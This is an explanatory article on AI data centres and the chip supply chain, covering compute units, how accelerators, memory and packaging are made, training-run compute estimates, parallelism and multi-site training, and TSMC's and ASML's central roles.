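# AI data centres and the chip supply chain: NVIDIA, TSMC, Stargate and the concentration of compute

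## How AI chips are made and joined into data centres

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The most important part of those computers is the accelerator, or AI chip, a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. NVIDIA, a Californian company, designs most of the accelerators on the market but owns no chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of NVIDIA's chips, using Dutch lithography machines, and joins them to memory from Korean and American suppliers. Other firms assemble the servers and construct the buildings. The companies best known for AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use the finished data centres, often as tenants.

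### Compute and its units

Compute means both the capacity of a set of chips and the amount of calculation a task uses. Its basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers that need not be whole. Training runs are measured in total FLOP, and chip speed in FLOP per second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and produces much of the public data on the subject, compares a training run with a consumer chip in *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The AI processor in a 2024 iPad Pro performs about 3.8 × 10¹³ operations a second, so it would need about 400,000 years to do the same work.

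Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, using a very large body of data, to improve its outputs. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The same accelerators can do both. NVIDIA told shareholders in its *2026 Annual Review* (2026) that inference had overtaken training as the dominant workload.

A plain count of chips is a poor measure of compute, since a new accelerator can be several times as fast as an old one. Analysts therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database gives the formula:

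H100e = combined peak speed of the chips in FLOP per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the peak speed of one H100 on 8-bit numbers. It is half the 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on NVIDIA's data sheet, because that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs do not use sparsity. A site whose chips could together perform 2 × 10²¹ operations a second would count as roughly a million H100e. The unit leaves out memory and networking, and the choice of 8-bit numbers suits training better than inference, which more often runs on shorter numbers.

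### From a design to a finished chip

Designing a chip takes a year or longer. According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, engineers start from broad performance targets, divide the circuit into components, and design each component or license a ready-made one. Software then converts this abstract description into a physical layout. Along the way, the engineers simulate the circuit and sometimes prove mathematically that parts of its logic are correct. They also have to choose a foundry (a company that makes chips for others) early on, because every design targets one process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, and the foundry supplies the data needed to design for it. Moving a finished design to a different foundry would mean redoing much of the work.

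NVIDIA's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which evolved from chips for video games. Google and Amazon design more specialised accelerators for their own data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of chip components, Broadcom is Google's long-standing partner on the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), while Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops the Trainium chip with support from firms such as Marvell and Alchip. Google deployed its second TPU 27 months after the first, and the next two followed at 15-month intervals.

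The foundry prints the circuit with lithography machines, which project a pattern of light onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the machine produces by vaporising droplets of tin with a laser. Metavert's *Semiconductor Fabrication* explains that the only supplier of EUV machines is ASML, a Dutch company that makes no chips itself. Dylan Patel, who heads the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, put the world's output of these machines at only about 70 a year, the investment platform Longport reported.

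TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines lay down a thin film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, and expose it to light through a photomask, a kind of stencil that carries the designer's pattern. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and etching removes the material under the gaps. The factory repeats this cycle with different materials and masks, first for the transistors and then for the layers of metal wiring above them. The process takes hundreds of steps, but it treats the entire wafer at once, so a factory can make trillions of transistors in a reasonable time. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators use TSMC's 4NP process, and the newer Rubin generation uses the finer N3P, according to SemiAnalysis.

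A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, the bare rectangles of silicon that will become chips. Epoch AI estimates that 50 to 85% of dies typically pass testing at advanced nodes, with large dies, such as those for accelerators, at the lower end. One wafer supplies dozens of usable accelerator dies.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in their own factories. They stack memory chips and run connections vertically through the silicon to move data faster, because an accelerator can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. Each generation of accelerator carries more HBM, from 80 gigabytes on an H100 to 288 on the B300, a late Blackwell model.

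Advanced packaging joins the processor dies to the memory. TSMC's version is called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The processor and the memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon that contains only wiring, and the interposer sits on a substrate that connects the package to a circuit board. SemiAnalysis notes that manufacturing the interposer resembles ordinary wafer fabrication. If the joining fails, the manufacturer has to throw away both the processor die and the memory attached to it.

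Estimates of how long production takes depend on where the count starts. The electronics trade association ECIA says semiconductors in general take from 12 weeks to more than 6 months, of which final assembly and testing can take 4 to 8 weeks. For AI chips, Epoch AI places fabrication of the processor die about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, and packaging about 8 weeks before. In a separate component model, Epoch AI allows 10 weeks for the die, counted from when the wafer is complete. Epoch AI treats its figures as working assumptions with wide ranges around them.

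The steps can take place in different countries. In October 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the first Blackwell wafer from TSMC's plant in Phoenix, which NVIDIA marked in *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence*. Ten days later the trade magazine I-Connect007 reported in *Nvidia’s Blackwell Chips Made in Arizona Still Head to Taiwan* (2025) that NVIDIA still depended on Taiwan to finish the chips. In its 2026 review, NVIDIA named Amkor and SPIL as partners for advanced packaging in the United States and said it expected American production to increase over the coming year.

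### From a chip to a campus

NVIDIA hires contract manufacturers, including Hon Hai (also known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet, to assemble and test its final products. Increasingly, these manufacturers assemble whole racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. The standard Blackwell rack, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs) to direct them. The later Rubin generation keeps this layout. EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026) describes a new rack from the Taiwanese server maker ASUS with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs.

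Networking joins racks into a cluster, a set of accelerators connected closely enough to work on one job. Inside a rack, NVIDIA's GPUs exchange data over NVLink, a very fast link. Data travel between racks over InfiniBand or Ethernet, which are more general networks. NVIDIA sells equipment for all three, and it states in the *Business* section of its 2026 annual filing that hundreds of thousands of GPUs can operate as a single giant computer.

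A campus is a piece of land with one or more data-centre buildings on it. It is easy to confuse with a cluster, because an operator may use a whole campus for one training run or divide it among many jobs and customers. The word "chip" is also ambiguous. NVIDIA's GB200 is a module of two GPUs and a CPU, and the NVL72 rack contains 36 of these modules. Epoch AI has found that "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" in an industry source usually refers to 50,000 GPUs. Interpreting the phrase as 50,000 modules would double the estimated GPU count, and interpreting it as 50,000 racks would multiply the count by 72.

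Each of these racks draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a non-AI data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so operators pump liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips. The liquid passes its heat to water, which carries it outdoors to large chillers or cooling towers. A substation supplies electricity from the grid, on-site gas turbines, or both, and diesel generators provide backup.

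The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to the overview page of Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Installing the chips takes less time. Epoch AI assumes in its models that an accelerator is first used about three months after it is sold. A developer therefore has to secure land and power well before TSMC starts on the wafers for the site's chips.

Power serves as the common measure of a site's size, and here two quantities matter. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. Total facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. To get from one to the other, analysts multiply:

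total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power, and "peak" PUE compares capacities instead of average consumption. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. A site with 1,000 megawatts of IT power would need 1,200 to 1,400 megawatts in all, so comparing one company's IT power with another's facility power would overstate the second company's relative capacity by 20 to 40 percent.

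Both quantities describe capacity. Actual consumption is lower, and Epoch AI estimates that it typically averages 60 to 80% of capacity because hardware is sometimes idle or under maintenance. Capacity figures can also refer either to what is already operating or to what the owner plans. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the site at the top of the November list had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power in operation and 1,925 megawatts projected for 2028.

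### Who designs, makes, owns and uses a chip

One company can design an AI accelerator, another make it, a third own it and a fourth use it. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, NVIDIA designs the chips, TSMC makes them, Oracle supplies the computing capacity and OpenAI uses it. A fifth company, Crusoe, develops the campus. Google, by contrast, fills most of these roles itself. It designs the TPU with Broadcom, owns the chips and uses many of them, though TSMC manufactures them. Google also rents TPUs to outside customers.

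Any statement about who controls compute needs to distinguish between the chips' designer, their location and their users. A government that restricts NVIDIA's sales is regulating the designer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States, but added that location does not determine who uses it, since many systems are available remotely through cloud services. Users are the hardest to identify, because AI developers rent capacity under contracts that are often secret. Epoch AI concedes that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much of it they use. NVIDIA's sales records would not fully identify the users either, as some of its direct customers are server makers and distributors that resell the hardware.

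### Where the figures come from

There is no public register of AI chips, so researchers combine records made for other purposes. These include the details of training runs that AI developers sometimes publish, chip companies' accounts for investors, local authorities' permits for generators and buildings, and commercial satellite photographs of the sites. Researchers also use company announcements, though these may describe plans that later change.

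Published company data often lack the figures needed to measure AI chip production. Companies report revenue by business segment, so Epoch AI estimates the number of accelerators by dividing that revenue by estimated prices and assuming a mix of products. TSMC publishes its revenue by process node but not its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry analysts for that figure. Memory makers do not consistently report HBM separately from other memory.

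Estimates for a building take more steps. Analysts usually count the cooling units in a satellite image, work out from the size and number of fans how much heat those units can remove, and derive the IT power from that. If nobody has disclosed which chips are inside, they infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the hall opened. They then divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, to get the number of chips, and convert that number into H100e. An error at any step carries through to the final figure. Epoch AI calculates that its figure for IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so a site listed at 1,000 megawatts probably has between 710 and 1,400. The H100e figure for the same site is usually less certain, since it also depends on the guess about the chips. Where a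 company has disclosed its chips, analysts can work from chips to power instead, and the result is more reliable.

Epoch AI's database is also incomplete, because small sites are hard to find and permit records are easier to get in some countries than in others. In early December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is itself an estimate, which Epoch AI builds from chip sales.

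## Published training runs and the need for large clusters

Training reports are more direct evidence than satellite images or sales figures, because a developer knows how many chips it used and for how long. The leading companies now publish little of this information, so the most detailed accounts are those that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. Newer disclosures give less detail, but they show how much larger the clusters have become.

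### How much compute a training run takes

One way to calculate a run's compute starts from the model. Its parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and its training data consist of tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words. The usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process a token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) credits this rule's wide use to scaling studies by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each token, so only the parameters in use count.

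The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes into useful calculation for the model. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. An H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, which are common in training, is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, half the 8-bit speed that defines the H100e. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so:

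100,000 × 7,776,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

By the first formula, that much compute would train a model with a trillion active parameters on about 51 trillion tokens. A single H100 would need more than 24,000 years to do this. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, so the remaining ways to increase training compute are to use more chips, use faster chips or raise their utilisation.

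| Chips | Days | Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100 | 90 | 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 16,384 H100 | 90 | 40% | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 H100 | 180 | 40% | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 H100 | 90 | 20% | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 B300 | 90 | 40% | 7.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 B300 | 90 | 18% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

The last row uses a measured utilisation figure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% utilisation on B300s in steady operation, and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. A B300 has more than twice the peak speed of an H100, but at 18% utilisation it does no more useful work than an H100 at 40%.

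Outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation, and the guess can greatly change their estimate of compute. *Thomson* (2026) calculates a model's compute for the European Union's AI Act. Its estimate was about 2.2 times as high using utilisation measured on a smaller model as it was assuming 30%.

### Splitting a model across chips

One chip could not train a frontier model even with unlimited time, because the model would not fit in its memory. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, about ten times the memory of an H100. Training also needs memory for other data, including the gradients, which are the calculated adjustments to the parameters.

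Memory bandwidth, the speed at which data move between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units, is a separate limit. A chip that uses each parameter only once per fetch will spend most of its time waiting for data. In training, the chip can use each parameter on many tokens before fetching another, which keeps the arithmetic units busier. Engineers therefore need to divide the model finely enough to fit in each chip's memory, while leaving each chip enough work between memory fetches and messages to other chips.

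Developers can divide a training run among GPUs in several ways, and Meta combined three of them for most of its Llama 3 training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an arrangement of 16,384 GPUs as 8 × 16 × 128. Meta split each layer of the model across 8 GPUs, divided the layers into 16 stages, and ran 128 of the resulting groups in parallel on different data.

The 8 stands for tensor parallelism, which splits each table of parameters across eight GPUs. The GPUs have to combine their partial results inside every layer of the model before they can continue, and they have little other work to do during the exchange. Meta therefore kept each group of eight within a single server, where NVLink connects the GPUs.

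The 16 stands for pipeline parallelism. Here each group of GPUs holds a different set of layers and passes its results on to the next group, as on an assembly line. Each batch runs forwards through the groups and then backwards, to calculate the gradients. The messages are smaller, but the later groups have nothing to do at the start and the end of a batch, and the first group has to wait in the middle. Meta's engineers give the cost as:

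idle time ÷ working time = (groups − 1) ÷ (stages per group × pieces per batch)

With 16 groups, 16 pieces and one stage per group, the GPUs would be idle for almost as long as they worked. Giving each group eight smaller stages reduces idle time to 12% of working time but requires more messages.

One complete copy of the model occupies 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs. The last number, also 128, is the number of copies, each training on different text, which is called data parallelism. After every step the copies average their gradients so that they all continue from the same parameters. This involves a large volume of data, but GPUs can send much of it while they are still calculating, so data parallelism is the best method for the slowest links. Its limit is that adding copies without increasing the total batch leaves less work for each, and Meta's utilisation fell from 43% to 41% when it went from 8,192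 GPUs to 16,384.

Mixtures of experts add expert parallelism, which puts the sub-networks on different chips. Each token must then be sent to its experts and back at each expert layer, although the arithmetic per token is small. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that carries out nearly all of this communication while the chips are computing. NVIDIA reports that frontier training has converged on mixtures of experts and that communication increasingly determines how well this training scales.

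Distance between GPUs adds to these difficulties by delaying messages. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Meta's newer network, messages to another rack in the same zone took 7 times as long as messages within a rack. Messages to another zone took 15 times as long, and messages to another building 30 times.

### Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Meta budgeted 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the 405-billion-parameter model. Each GPU achieved 400 trillion operations a second, so 16,384 GPUs would need about 67 days.

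Over 54 days of training, Meta counted 466 interruptions to the job. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, or about one unexpected stop every three hours. Because the copies work in step, a single broken GPU can force the entire job to restart. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and the job still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. The GPUs also stopped and started together, which could instantly change the site's power draw by tens of megawatts.

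At the same failure rate per GPU, a job with 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour. This is only a rough guide because failure rates vary between jobs. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-GPU job at Meta, a failure rate per GPU several times higher than Llama 3's.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a much smaller cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used to train Llama 3. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours in total, including 2.664 million for the main training stage.

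The hours are believable. Combined with the formula, they imply that the H800s ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), which models the compute somewhat differently, predicted 2.5 million hours.

DeepSeek calculated the widely quoted cost of $5.576 million by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 each. It states that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, methods and data. The figure also doesn't show what the company paid for its cluster or staff. DeepSeek transferred some reasoning ability to V3 from one of its R1 models, but the cost table has no line for training that model.

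### Clusters of 100,000 chips

The largest clusters have since grown to at least six times the size of Llama 3's. Si and colleagues built their communication software for Llama 4 and describe starting up jobs on 96,000 GPUs. A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs often needs several buildings, so Meta joined nearby buildings into one network. It also widened the connections between zones, which can now carry more than a third of the traffic that the GPUs can generate, up from a seventh in the Llama 3 network.

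OpenAI passed the same mark in 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, wrote of "100K+" units of "NVLink72", which PC Gamer took to mean racks. Brockman's wording makes clear that the figure refers to GPUs, and The Next Web (2026) pointed out that 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs, far more than any known training cluster. Huang also said that 400,000 GPUs were coming next, a plan from which NVIDIA stands to earn a great deal.

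Executives gave these figures without stating utilisation or duration, so nobody can work out GPT-6 Astra's training compute from them. Published benchmark figures are more precise but much smaller. Microsoft's *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026) describes an 8,192-GPU cluster as the largest cluster of GB200 racks in the MLPerf Training benchmark.

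Keeping every GPU synchronized becomes impractical at this scale. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that problems start at about 32,000 GPUs. It proposes treating each copy of the model, which runs on several thousand GPUs, as a unit that can fail independently. The other copies continue training while the failed one reloads its parameters and catches up.

### Training across several sites

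A training job that can span several buildings might also span several campuses, and a company short of power at one site has good reason to try. Data parallelism is the natural method because each site can hold complete copies of the model and exchange only gradients.

Splitting a training run between sites is difficult because the sites have to exchange so much data. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated a model of 5 billion parameters on two sites, with training steps of five seconds. Ordinary data parallelism needed a link of 21 gigabits a second to keep the chips calculating 90% of the time. Gradients grow in proportion to the parameters, so a model the size of the largest Llama 3 would need roughly 1,700 gigabits a second. A large company could install such a link between two campuses, but would have to plan it well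 in advance.

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, reduces the need for such links. Google DeepMind researchers introduced it for language models in 2023. Every site, or "learner", starts with the same parameters and trains by itself for a number of steps, H. The learners then compare where they ended up. With M learners, the average change is:

average change = (1 ÷ M) × sum over learners of (starting parameters − parameters after H steps)

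A second optimisation procedure updates the shared model using this average in place of a gradient, and the next round begins. The learners communicate once every H steps (24 in Google's recent tests) instead of at every step, which divides the total traffic by about H.

Two later versions reduce the waiting. Streaming DiLoCo splits the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues, so the link never has to carry everything at once. Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, also lets the learners run at different speeds. A central program collects updates from whichever learners are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. A learner that fails can rejoin later by copying its state from a working one.

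Google tried this on real hardware, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States, on links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the run was about as fast as one with all the learners in the same data centre, and more than 20 times as fast as ordinary data parallelism over the same links. The second comparison favours the method, and the paper calls it somewhat contrived, because anyone planning a large run across regions would reserve more bandwidth.

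Google's summary of the simulations also needs care, because it compares Decoupled DiLoCo with a conventional method that cannot continue with fewer chips when some fail. With 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, Decoupled DiLoCo spent 88% of the available chip time on useful training, against 27% for the conventional method. A system that can continue with fewer chips reached 58%.

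Quality fell only slightly, with average benchmark accuracy of 64.1% against 64.4% for conventional training. After further training, the DiLoCo model scored lower than the conventional one on a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4) but higher on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). Sixteen learners did slightly worse than eight. Other researchers still see a loss of quality from merging separately trained copies, which is the starting point of *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026). *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) loosens the coordination further to suit consumer-grade connections, with results comparable to or nearly the same as DiLoCo's.

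The main weakness of this evidence is its small scale. In Google's largest quality comparison by compute, training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²² FLOP. The worked example above uses 10,000 times as much compute. Google found that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, but nobody can be sure that the trend continues over four more orders of magnitude.

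DiLoCo also still requires clusters. Each learner has to hold at least one complete copy of the model on GPUs joined by fast links, and one copy of Llama 3 took 128 GPUs. To match a single cluster of 100,000 GPUs, eight learners would need about 12,500 each. So the method could replace one enormous site with several very large ones, and even that would complicate any regulation that relies on finding the biggest sites. Training a frontier model on thousands of small, scattered machines is much further off.

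### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning divides more easily. In this later stage of training, the model produces many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make good answers more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts 2 FLOP per parameter for each token the model generates and 6 for learning from it. Some methods add another 2 to compare the model with a reference model. Generating answers therefore takes a fifth to a quarter of the arithmetic.

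Generating answers takes a larger share of the chips' time than of the computation, because a model writes one token after another and does little computation with each parameter it fetches. If generation ran at 5% utilisation and learning at 30%, generation would occupy two-thirds of the chip time. The groups of chips that generate answers can work without communicating with each other, as long as they receive problems and an occasional fresh copy of the parameters. For a model the size of Llama 3's largest, sending that copy over a link of 5 gigabits a second would take about 22 minutes. The drawback is that some answers come from a slightly outdated model.

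The reinforcement learning stage can also be small. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model with 456 billion parameters, used 512 H800 GPUs for three weeks for this stage, costing about $530,000.

### Final runs, experiments and inference

The case for giant clusters rests on the final training run, which produces the released model, but that run accounts for a minority of what companies spend on research and development (R&D) compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share at three companies. It was 9.6% at OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the stock exchange.

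The rest goes to experiments and other development work. Companies test ideas at several scales before they commit a cluster to one design for months. They also do basic research, train models they never release, and use models to generate training data. DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure excludes its spending on this work. The pattern appears even in tiny projects. For *It's All Training* (2026), producing the final dataset took 6,145 of 16,044 GPU-hours, and exploratory work took the rest.

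Denain and Wu estimated these shares by converting each model's training compute into dollars, using assumed ranges for utilisation and the price of a GPU-hour. The results are rough. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video models, whose training compute is especially uncertain, are excluded. These are also shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of the computation is probably higher. Under any plausible correction, final runs would still account for less than half of the total at all three companies.

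Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier can skip some experiments by learning from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, and data from three companies isn't enough to tell.

A company can spread both experiments and inference across multiple sites, because each experiment is a separate job and inference handles each user's request separately. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025 and had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of that year. A training run on 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, each equivalent to roughly 2.3 H100s, would have occupied about 13% of that capacity.

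## Manufacturing data and the dependence on TSMC

Clusters of this size depend on a few suppliers: ASML for EUV machines, TSMC for processor dies and packaging, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for memory. Each step has so few suppliers that losing one would delay everything after it.

TSMC reports its revenue, profit and capital spending every quarter, and its executives answer analysts' questions. Figures for its packaging capacity and each customer's share of its wafers come from bank analysts, research firms and suppliers who speak anonymously to the Taiwanese trade press.

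### EUV lithography

Light with a shorter wavelength can print a finer pattern in one exposure. Older lithography machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and EUV machines use 13.5. A factory can still print fine patterns with the older machines by dividing a layer among several masks, but each extra exposure takes time and has to line up with the last. EUV avoids much of that work, but the machines are far harder to build. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and reflect off extremely smooth mirrors.

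ASML has 100% of the market for EUV machines. Nikon and Canon compete with it only in older types of machine. Foundries and memory makers have to share ASML's limited output. Customers short of memory have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). During the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst said ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028 and asked whether TSMC feared that rivals would take it. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, answered that technology, manufacturing and customers' trust mattered most.

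ASML also sells a newer version, High-NA EUV, which prints finer lines but exposes only about 429 square millimetres of the wafer at a time instead of 858. A large accelerator die nearly fills the larger area, so a factory using High-NA would have to print the die in two exposures and stitch the halves together. According to *台积电法说会*, 张's account of TSMC's third-quarter earnings call, Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC would adopt High-NA in 2030, when he expected it to be mature and cheap enough. He denied that adopting it later than competitors would put TSMC at a disadvantage.

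### TSMC's processes and the other foundries

Process names such as "3-nanometre" no longer refer to the size of any part of the transistor. NVIDIA's Blackwell dies are made with TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes, and its Rubin dies with the 3-nanometre family. TSMC reported that in the third quarter of 2026, the 5-nanometre family accounted for 28% of its wafer revenue, the 3-nanometre family for 33%, and the new 2-nanometre process for 8%. It attributed 68% of its total revenue to high-performance computing, which covers AI accelerators and other processors.

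TSMC makes essentially all the processor dies in the accelerators of the four big American designers, NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon. Samsung is the closest alternative with AI customers of its own. techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* cites Groq's inference chips and Tesla's AI4 and AI5 processors as examples of Samsung's competition with TSMC. Intel also makes chips for other companies and has strong support from the US government.

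Long lead times hold both of them back. Wei told analysts in July that it takes more than five years to develop a process and a product, prepare the factories and reach high volume, and five to seven years for A14, the generation after 2-nanometre. A customer also has to study a foundry's process and make test chips before it can commit to a design. Wei has an obvious interest in saying so, but his account is consistent with the fact that engineers design a chip for one foundry's process from the start.

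Terafab, a new chip-manufacturing project from Tesla and SpaceX, may end up working with TSMC. 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that TSMC was discussing a partnership with it. Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared factory.

### How defects reduce the number of dies

Large dies are hard to make because a bigger area is more likely to contain a defect. The number of dies that fit on a wafer is roughly:

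dies per wafer ≈ (π × d² ÷ 4A) − (π × d ÷ √(2A))

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a die of 800 square millimetres, the result is 88.4 − 23.6, or about 65 dies. The unusable rim and the gaps left for the saw reduce this to about 60.

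If defects fall at random, the share of dies with none is:

share without defects = e^(−A × D)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre, and A is now 8 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an average die has 0.8 defects and 45% of dies have none. If the same wafer held dies of 1 square centimetre, about the size of a phone processor, 90% of them would have no defects.

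An accelerator consists largely of copies of the same core, so the maker can switch off a faulty core and sell the chip instead of discarding it. The full H100 design, for example, has 144 cores, and NVIDIA sells its main version with 132 active. The table assumes that cores cover four-fifths of the die and that the maker can tolerate one defect in that area.

| Defects per cm² | Perfect dies, out of 60 | Dies saved by switching off a core | Total usable |
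|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 13 | 53 |
| 0.10 | 27 | 17 | 44 |
| 0.20 | 12 | 16 | 28 |

The defect densities are illustrative. In the middle row, selling partly disabled chips raises output by more than 60% from the same number of wafers. Blackwell and Rubin accelerators contain two large dies each, so those 44 dies would make 22 accelerators. Epoch AI's yield range of 50 to 85% would mean 30 to 51 usable dies out of 60.

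### High-bandwidth memory

HBM makers thin the memory chips, stack them and bond each stack to a base die. Vertical connections let the stack exchange data over far more wires than an ordinary memory module has. According to a press report that Parekh quotes in *Yet another AI Chip Bottleneck in Asia*, NVIDIA's Rubin uses eight stacks of 12 chips each, so one accelerator needs 96 memory chips.

Small failure rates compound when memory chips are stacked. If each of 12 bonding steps succeeded 99% of the time and any failure ruined the stack, about 89% of stacks would work (0.99¹²). At 97% per step, 69% would. Accelerator designers also have to test and approve each supplier's stacks, so a new memory maker cannot simply fill a gap in supply.

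The three established suppliers account for the whole market, though their exact shares are uncertain. All three were effectively sold out when Epoch AI reviewed the supply in May 2026, and it expected the shortage to last through 2027. Prices also reflect the shortage. Wei said in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with TSMC's 68%.

HBM is also the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while processor dies stayed at 13 to 14% and packaging fell from 19% to 15%. The four American designers spent about $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for around two-thirds of the increase.

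### CoWoS and its alternatives

In a CoWoS package, the processor and memory are joined by thousands of short connections between them. These run through an interposer, which has much finer wiring than an ordinary circuit board. Epoch AI notes that conventional packaging cannot make connections dense enough for a modern AI chip.

TSMC's success rate at this step is over 98%, according to Monica Chen of the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026). Failures are still costly, because the dies and memory inside a package account for about three-quarters of its component cost. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) lists high scrap costs, thick packages and limited capacity among the weaknesses of CoWoS that competitors could exploit.

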